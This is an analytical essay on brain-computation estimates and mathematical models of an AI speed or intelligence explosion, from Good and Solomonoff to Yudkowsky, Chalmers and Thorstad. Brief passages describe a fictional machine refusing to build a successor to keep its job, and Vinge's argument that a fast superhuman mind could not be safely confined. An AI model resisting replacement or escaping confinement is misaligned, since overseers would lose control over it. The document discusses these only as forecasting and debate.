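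But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If a machine of 30,000 MIPS had won, Moravec could just as plausibly have put the efficiency at one part in 3,000. Only a machine that needed more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov would have cast doubt on the estimate. Kasparov also plainly did not examine 200 million positions a second. When two players get equal results by such different methods, we can infer little about how much computation one uses from how much the other uses.

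### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The main claim of Moravec's 1998 paper is that AI improves as fast as AI researchers get access to faster hardware. The record appeared to contradict him, because computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990 while AI improved little.

Moravec answered that AI researchers had not received the faster machines. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, military money after Sputnik gave AI access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. Budgets shrank after the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. The price of computing fell about as fast as the budgets, so each generation of researchers worked with roughly 1 MIPS. Some had also learned from McCarthy and others that they didn't need more.

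After 1990 computers could hardly get any cheaper, so they got faster instead. By Moravec's count, the power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. In those years programs began to recognize speech and robots drove across country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, so few people would have attempted it.

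The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections. First, if progress depended on the speed of a typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Second, the areas where progress had tracked hardware, such as chess, vision and speech, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Those researchers worked on problems that they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where faster hardware might not help.

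Moravec answered the first objection partly from experience. In 1992 he had tried to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 effective MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He then built a simple model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, computers start at 100 MIPS, and their power per dollar doubles yearly. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach 100 million MIPS in about year 20. If the field keeps only 125 of them and spends the savings on hardware, they get there in year 17. Ten researchers with $10 million machines get there in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, since many depend on luck and luck requires "enough lottery tickets".

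This was a bigger concession than he seems to have noticed. If AI needs a large amount of human trial and error as well as computing power, a parity date is at best the earliest date AI could arrive. Hanson pointed out that the alternative is absurd, because if researchers were equally productive in any number, the world should stop AI research at once and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

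Moravec answered the second objection by arguing that the champions of abstract reasoning had copied only the conscious surface of thought, and that most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but maintained that in 1998 the lack of it was holding them back. This reply doesn't refute Hanson's point about selection, because good evidence that vision needs fast computers isn't evidence that everything else does.

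In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He chose a price of about $1,000 because a machine that does a person's work has to cost less than the person. The commentator David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million on such a machine sooner, given that a little more money might buy one smarter than humans. Moravec thought it would take hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need. His date for AI itself was less settled. In the same exchange he spoke of working towards AI "around 2020", but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

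### Counting synapses

Other authors counted signals across the whole brain. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He considered this an upper figure, because many neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a program might not need to copy all that redundancy. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure.

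Using the upper figure, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach parity in 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time. The formula gives slightly earlier dates, the beginning of 2014 and of 2022. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate. He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

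The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 1997, $2,000 of specialized chips could perform about 2 billion calculations per second, and he assumed that this would double every year. Closing the gap, a factor of ten million, would take 23 doublings, which gave him a date of 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure around 2010 and personal computers around 2020.

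### Carlsmith's four methods

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith asked the more careful question of what amount of computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. His summary of the report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), compares this to planning a bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough for a new one, but not the smallest number that would do. After talking to more than 30 experts, he considered four methods.

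Carlsmith trusted the *mechanistic method* most, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes crossing synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computation needed to determine when each neuron fires fits within the same range. He thought learning probably does too, and that other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical signals, add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

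The *functional method* scales up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Even if Moravec's retina figure is right, then, the whole brain could need anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Deep neural networks, programs with many layers of simple units trained on examples, predict the retina's output better but use far more computation. Scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these figures little weight, partly because nobody had shown that the networks need to be so large.

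The *limit method* relies on Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Turning this into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP a computer would need to replace it. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

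He only briefly discussed the *communication method*, which infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a version of this method. It estimates how many links in a network the brain can follow per second, then assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a handful of supercomputers. This gives 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not checked whether the ratio holds for brains.

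Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He didn't turn these figures into a date for AI. He noted that existing computers reached the estimates he found most plausible, but that someone would still have to create the software.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent authors have not agreed on a figure, and several rely on Carlsmith's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it to 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a second, because the brain is so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ a second as a unit for comparison and warns that a computer of that speed would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

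The highest recent figure comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). It allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing and assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A second calculation, from the brain's information content, gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom to show how uncertain such estimates are. Their figures for simulating a brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

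The table treats instructions, calculations and FLOP as equal, which is accurate enough for gaps this large.

| Source | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Basis | Forecast date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10 million machine before 2010; $1,000 machine by 2030 |
| Majority at the 1992 workshop, in Vinge | None reported | Moravec's view | 2002 to 2032 |
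| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | Home computers before 2030 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | Links between groups of cortical neurons | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ (upper figure) | Signals through synapses | Supercomputers 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Neural connections | Personal computers about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Brain functions | Supercomputers about 2010; personal computers about 2020 |
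| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, in AI Impacts | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ | Simulation at three levels of detail | $1 million supercomputers in 2019, 2033 or 2044 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ probably enough | Four methods | None |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | Maximum firing rates; information content | None |
| *GATE*, 2025 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Carlsmith's figure, raised | None |
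| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | 10¹⁶ | Synaptic events | None |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how often neurons fire. Bostrom assumed 100 times a second, Kurzweil 200, and Carlsmith an average of at most once. If Bostrom had used one spike a second, his estimate would have been 2.5 × 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's preferred figure, instead of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The neuromorphic estimate is so high in large part because it uses maximum firing rates.

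The estimates also differ in what the computer has to do. Moravec wanted a program that gets the same results as a piece of brain by any method, so he could leave out whatever didn't affect them. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to simulate the brain itself. Their 10¹⁸ covers a network of spiking neurons, their 10²² adds the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, and their 10²⁵ adds the cells' chemistry. More measurements of the brain could show how much of this electrical and chemical detail affects what a person can do, which is the main thing neuroscientists don't know. But they won't reconcile Moravec's estimate with Sandberg and Bostrom's, because the two are for different tasks.

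### The cost of a thousandfold error

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date of parity by only about ten doublings of computer speed, since ten doublings multiply speed by about 1,000. That takes 10 years if speed doubles every year, 15 if it doubles every eighteen months and 20 if it doubles every two years. For a tenfold error, Bostrom put the delay at three to five years. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest brain estimate is ten million times their lowest, but the corresponding supercomputer dates are only 25 years apart.

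If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date of parity by only about 15 years. Forecasters with very different pictures of the brain could therefore all expect parity in the early twenty-first century, and their agreement on the date is no evidence that any of them had the brain right. If the doubling time stretched to four years, the same error would move the date by 40 years. Some disagreements are large enough to matter even at the faster rate. AI Impacts found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, a gap of 53 doublings, or 80 years at eighteen months each.

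### What one chip delivers

By 2020, on Carlsmith's figures, a V100, a data-centre processor that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This matched Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, but at ten times the price he forecast. A forum post, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, gives 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 at $1,599. That is slightly less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although the buyer still needs a computer to put it in. Moravec's hardware forecast for the 2020s was therefore about right. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip of the same generation, reaches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at reduced precision.

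The post argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on what AI with general human abilities would need. A commenter replied that brain signals are highly sparse and that the comparison overlooks basic differences in how graphics chips run neural circuits.

Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS of the brain's computing speed. The RTX 4090 nearly matches his figure for speed but has only 24,000 megabytes of memory on the card, about a four-thousandth of his figure for memory.

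## Faster minds building faster computers, 1965 to 2013

A machine at hardware parity would, at best, think about as fast as a person. The growth claim is about what happens once people use such a machine to design computers. I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, though he relied on machines becoming cleverer than people, not merely faster. Over the next thirty years other writers focused on speed, probably because engineers had long been doubling it, whereas nobody knew how to double intelligence or even measure it.

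### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought such a refusal wouldn't stop the process, because the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

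Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He didn't explain where the factor of two came from, though his argument depends heavily on it. If each improvement in intelligence cost a hundred times as much as the one before, the intelligence explosion would soon stop for lack of money.

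Good expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, which would make them perhaps a million times faster than the brain, pulse for pulse. He didn't think this was enough, because the human cortex has, by his count, about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and they work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, and he imagined an artificial neural network whose parts communicated through tiny radio transmitters. He allowed that he might be wrong, because neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity may be redundancy that a machine with reliable parts could do without.

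### A mind a million times faster

Vinge's prisoner, by contrast, simply thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so a year as the prisoner experiences it takes 31.6 seconds for them. Vinge used the example to argue against the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge guessed that a mind this fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it about 57,000 years to think.

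Vinge explained why faster thought should matter so much by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running these mental experiments at much higher speeds would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

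Vinge's comparison between people and other animals is better evidence for the power of intelligence than of speed. He attributes the difference to a new ability rather than a faster version of an old one. Human progress has also accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, though neurons have not become faster. And mental experiments only work when the thinker knows enough about the world. An engineer who doesn't know how a new material behaves at high temperature has to heat some to find out.

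If a computer at hardware parity can run a human-level program at human speed, running it a million times faster takes a million times as much computing power. That is twenty doublings, or thirty years at eighteen months each. The first human-level machine would probably have a much smaller speed advantage, or none. The argument for rapid takeoff therefore depends on machines being able to go from a small advantage to a huge one quickly.

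### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had spent most of his career on how machines can infer general rules from data, listed the milestones he expected AI to pass. They included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics, and finally a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. He thought the general theory was the worst bottleneck and might take 1 to 50 years. Once a human-level machine existed, he expected people to need little more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, which he considered roughly equal to all the creative scientists and engineers in computing.

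From that point he used a mathematical model. Let *c* be the size of the research community, including both people and machines, measured so that *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The model has two equations:

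dc/dt = Rx

d ln x/dt = Ac

In the first, the community grows at a rate equal to the money spent times the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once artificial researchers have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

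The two equations can be combined into one. The second is equivalent to dx/dt = Acx, and the first lets us replace *x* on the right-hand side with (dc/dt)/R. This gives

dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt).

The right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/(2R), so *x* and Ac²/(2R) always grow by the same amount. Both *x* and *c* start at 1, which means that x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Multiplying by R gives the growth of the community:

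dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, so its doubling time is constant. Here, once *c* is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its *square*, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 10 times the human community to 20 times takes about seven months, and going from 20 to 40 takes three and a half. The infinitely many doublings from 10 times onward take about fourteen months in total. For any positive budget, *c* therefore becomes infinite at a definite time T.

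Solomonoff's values for T are slightly too high. Integrating his equation gives the figures in the right-hand column.

| R | T according to Solomonoff | T by integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The errors are only five to seven weeks, so they don't affect his argument. The size of the budget matters little, since cutting it to a hundredth delays the infinity by less than 17 years. The speed of ordinary progress matters more. If people alone could halve the cost of computing every two years instead of four, T for R = 0.1 would fall from 11 years to about 7.

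To put dates on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million after forty years of ordinary progress. Spending $10 million a year from that point on corresponds to R = 0.1. The process would start in 2025 and reach infinity in 2036, if somebody has found the general theory and built the human-level machine by then.

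In an afterthought, he wrote that the $10 million might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he might also have overestimated the hardware needed, which could cancel this error. Two scientists working separately do about twice as much as one, but far more if they communicate well. The parts of a single large machine could share their ideas in every detail, while human scientists are limited to speech. A machine might therefore match the computer science community with much less than ten thousand brains' worth of hardware.

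### Solomonoff on his own infinity

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more factors of ten in improvement, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

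He therefore claimed only that the research community would probably grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. The previous hundred years had produced relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, large rockets and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of this arriving in a single year.

Even for this more modest claim, a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start to reach *c* = 100 with R = 0.1. That is roughly the "several orders of magnitude" that Solomonoff thought he could see coming. The timing is harder to believe, because when *c* reaches 100, only six weeks remain before the infinity and the price of computing is halving every two weeks. No factory could switch to a new kind of chip that often, however many brilliant designers it employed, so the breakdown Solomonoff warned about would come well before *c* reached 100.

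### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the argument to a few lines in *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay he announced on 18 November 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the central passage. Yudkowsky argued that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so if AIs do the work on faster and faster computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years. Once AIs reach human level, their speed would therefore double after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, three months and so on.

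The time for infinitely many doublings is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In this version the designers get no benefit from better chips until a whole doubling is complete. If each small improvement speeds them up at once, speed *x* follows the equation d ln x/dt = Ax, where A is now (ln 2)/2 because the doubling time is two years. Then dx/dt = Ax², so 1/x falls from 1 at the constant rate A. It reaches zero, which makes *x* infinite, after 1/A = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

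In this model, a fixed team of AIs gets faster just by moving to better chips, whereas Solomonoff's model needs a budget and a growing number of machines. When Yudkowsky previewed the argument on the mailing list, he claimed that it required only a "recursive Moore's Law", not enhanced intelligence.

The essay's date for the singularity was 2021. Yudkowsky calculated it from the speed of existing computers, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Earlier authors had calculated the date of hardware parity in the same way, and he added the shrinking doublings at the end. If the date includes the four years those doublings take, he expected parity in about 2017. The formula has no term for the time people need to write the program, so the date depends on the parity claim as much as on the growth claim.

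Supercomputers had passed Moravec's brain estimate long before 2017, and 2021 passed without a singularity. This is evidence against dating AI by its hardware, but only weak evidence about the shrinking doublings, which were supposed to begin only when AIs reached human level. Yudkowsky had abandoned the calculation long before 2021. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the essay was labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its date or its argument from hardware trends. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

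On 17 November 1996, the day before Yudkowsky announced the essay, Hanson objected on the list that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another member, denied that computer power doubled every two years. He thought chips were already approaching saturation and complained that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic about chips, which kept improving for decades.

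Hanson's request for a detailed argument is the more damaging of his two points. The two-year doubling time describes an entire industry, with its factories, suppliers and growing staff, but Yudkowsky treated it as the time that designers spend thinking. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he later asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had only 1998 computers to work with, or speed up if they received sealed computers from 2018. He didn't claim to know, but he rejected the idea that progress would fall to its 1998 pace. Better tools help designers, but not in proportion to the tools' speed. If the designer is an AI running on the chips, however, faster chips speed up the designer as well as the tools.

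### Chalmers on adding intelligence to speed

Chalmers argued that the speed and intelligence explosions work particularly well together. Suppose that in two subjective years a machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and that each successor can do the same. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed any finite level. Chalmers accepted that physics rules this out, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limits.

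A physical limit on speed alone would not delay superintelligence much. At 10 per cent a generation, intelligence takes 49 generations to grow a hundredfold, if it makes sense to measure it that way. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start and 2.6 times as intelligent. If their speed stopped increasing then, each of the remaining 39 generations would still take only about 17 hours, so all 39 would take about four weeks. Without any increase in speed, the 49 generations would take 98 years. In Chalmers's argument, the 10 per cent gain determines whether superintelligence arrives at all, and speed affects only how soon.

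He therefore looked most closely at what he called the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase leads to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, and faster computers would only bring the machines to this limit sooner.

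How people first create human-level AI also matters. Chalmers distinguished methods that people can easily extend from those they can't. Brain emulation, which copies a brain's internal processes in software, may be hard to extend, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Engineers could run the copy on faster hardware or in large numbers, so emulation fits the speed claim well. They would need another method to go far beyond human intelligence, though thousands of fast emulated researchers might find one. Chalmers thought machine learning would be easier to extend, since people could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

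### How hard the next improvement is

A small change to the continuous version of Yudkowsky's equation puts diminishing returns into the speed explosion. Let λ (lambda) be the return to research effort: doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power of λ. If λ is less than 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. Let β (beta) measure how much harder each advance becomes: every time computers double in speed, the same effort produces progress at a rate lower by a factor of 2 to the power of β. If the researchers are programs that run on the computers they are improving, their effort is proportional to *x*. The growth rate is then

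d ln x/dt = A·x^λ·x^(−β) = A·x^(λ−β).

When λ is larger than β, faster researchers more than make up for harder problems, and *x* becomes infinite after 1/(A(λ − β)) years. When the two are equal, computing power grows at a constant exponential rate. When β is larger, growth continues but keeps slowing. The table uses a starting doubling time of two years.

| λ − β | Years until computers are 1,000 times faster | Years until *x* is infinite |
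|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 28.9 |
| 0 | 19.9 | Never |
| −0.1 | 28.7 | Never |
| −0.5 | 177 | Never |

The top row, with λ = 1 and β = 0, represents Yudkowsky's original argument. Solomonoff's second equation makes the same assumptions about research. The mathematics has a sharp boundary at λ = β, but the time needed to reach a given speed changes gradually across it. A thousandfold increase takes 14 years just above the boundary and 29 just below it. Whether takeoff is rapid therefore depends on which of λ and β is larger and by how much.

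λ may also depend on how the machines use their extra computing power. Ten thousand separate AIs can waste effort on the same idea, as ten thousand people can. One AI that thinks ten thousand times faster has no colleagues to duplicate, and it never has to wait for someone else's result before taking the next step. This is a good reason to expect higher returns from speed than from numbers, and Solomonoff expected higher returns still from one large, closely connected mind. On the other hand, Moravec's point about luck favours a crowd of different researchers over one who keeps thinking along the same lines.

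### Factories that stay slow

The equations so far assume that research consists entirely of thinking. But chip designers also have to manufacture and test their designs, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the machines that etch the silicon.

Suppose thinking takes up half of the original two-year cycle, and manufacturing and testing the other half. The first doubling still takes two years. The next takes 18 months, because only the thinking speeds up, and the one after that takes 15. The cycle never gets shorter than a year, so computers never become infinitely fast. Ten doublings take 12 years, compared with just under four in Yudkowsky's version. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the original cycle, ten doublings take 5.6 years and the cycle shrinks towards ten weeks.

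Slow factories therefore rule out the infinity, but not necessarily a rapid takeoff. Computers that double in speed every ten weeks get more than 30 times faster each year. Faster designers might also shorten manufacturing and testing, for example by simulating a chip more thoroughly so that fewer test versions fail. But new generations of chips may need larger factories and longer tests, which could lengthen the cycle even if the thinking takes no time.

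In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked how a speed explosion would look to participants and to observers. He imagined a society of artificial minds in a simulated world, with the minds and the world running on the same accelerating computers. Because everything in the simulation speeds up together, life seems to the minds to go on at its normal pace, and they notice only that the outside world is slowing down. People outside see the society speed up until its activity becomes too fast and complex for them to follow, and it may end up looking like noise to them. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

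His distinction also makes the problem with factories easier to see. In the insiders' subjective time, Yudkowsky's rule is ordinary Moore's law, with a doubling every two years and no singularity. But that requires the factories to speed up as well. If they don't, designers who think a thousand times faster than people must wait 250 subjective years for a chip that takes three months to make. However much they thought about what to try next, they could rarely test their ideas.

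### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". By this time Yudkowsky's case no longer depended on Moore's law. His 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from Good's paper and treats the disagreement as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can invest its thinking in getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more and better thinking that it can invest again. The question is how large each return is compared with the investment that produced it.

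This restatement is broader than the speed argument, because a machine that couldn't get faster chips could still reinvest in better algorithms. It also lets people use evidence from outside the computer industry. Yudkowsky discussed human evolution, the productivity of human civilization and the record of chess programs. From evolution he argued that our ancestors' brains improved a great deal without needing ever stronger natural selection for each gain, so returns did not diminish sharply over that range. He recognised that this evidence is weak in one respect, because if the returns had been poor, no species would have become intelligent enough to ask about them. Evolution is also only indirect evidence about what happens when a mind redesigns itself, since no animal has ever done so.

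Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out.

### Are the growth assumptions plausible?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people, though he takes weaker claims about AI and economic growth more seriously. He says the claim that intelligence will grow so fast for so long is extraordinary, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough evidence for it. In his view, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a single slow stage can hold up an entire process, and physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller improvements in what computers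 can do.

For the point about ideas, Thorstad cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years. This is a serious problem for Solomonoff's second equation, because if progress were proportional to the size of the research community, an 18-fold increase would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

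But the same figure is less of a problem for the growth claim itself. Between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, the number of components rose by a factor of about 3 million. An 18-fold increase in effort was just enough to offset the growing difficulty over that period, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If λ is 1, then λ − β is 0.8, and *x* becomes infinite after 3.6 years instead of 2.9. New ideas for chips did get much harder to find, but slowly compared with the growth in computing power. Artificial researchers whose numbers or speed rose in step with that power would have more than offset the growing difficulty.

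This calculation assumes that machines can replace all the human researchers, that factories never slow progress, and that the trend of 1971 to 2014 will continue. As chips get closer to the physical limits of silicon, β could rise steeply, and data from earlier decades wouldn't show it. For hardware, Thorstad's points about slow stages and physical limits are therefore stronger than his point about ideas.

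Chess is a popular example of disappointing returns. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64 per cent of the time. The programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. CITP cited this against Good's argument because it suggests that exponential growth in a program's inputs may produce only steady growth in its ability.

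How bad this is depends on the scale. A 100-point Elo advantage gives odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. A linear rise in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can vanish on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggested replacing general intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming, where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. For the speed explosion, the ability that matters is chip design, and we can't infer from chess ratings how much sooner a better designer would finish the next chip.

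More recent versions of the argument don't rely on new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that improve only AI software and run it on existing chips. The analysis depends only on ordinary software improvements helping to produce more of them, not on a sudden jump in ability. Forethought points out that if software improved this way, regulators could no longer judge the abilities of leading AI systems from the amount of computing power behind them. Experiments are the slow stage in this version, because AI researchers still have to train and test new software on a limited supply of chips. Growth still depends on whether improvements speed up research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

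## Why a faster machine is not yet a mind

The growth equations all begin with machines that can already design chips as well as people do. Critics doubt that faster hardware would produce such machines, or that it would make them much cleverer once they existed. Their objections vary widely in strength. Running an exhaustive search a thousand times faster can improve the results very little. Programmers may not know what program to write. A faster mind may only have the same thoughts sooner. Some philosophers and at least one eminent physicist also argue that running a program is the wrong way to produce a mind.

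### How far ahead a chess program can see

In a typical chess position, the player to move has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. A program that looks one move ahead for each side must therefore examine about 35 × 35, or 1,225, positions. Chess programmers call a single move by one player a ply. An exhaustive search *d* plies deep examines about 35^d positions.

If the computer becomes 1,000 times faster, the program can look only about two plies further in the same time (one more move by each player), because 1,000 is slightly less than 35 squared. At eighteen months per doubling, that speedup takes 15 years.

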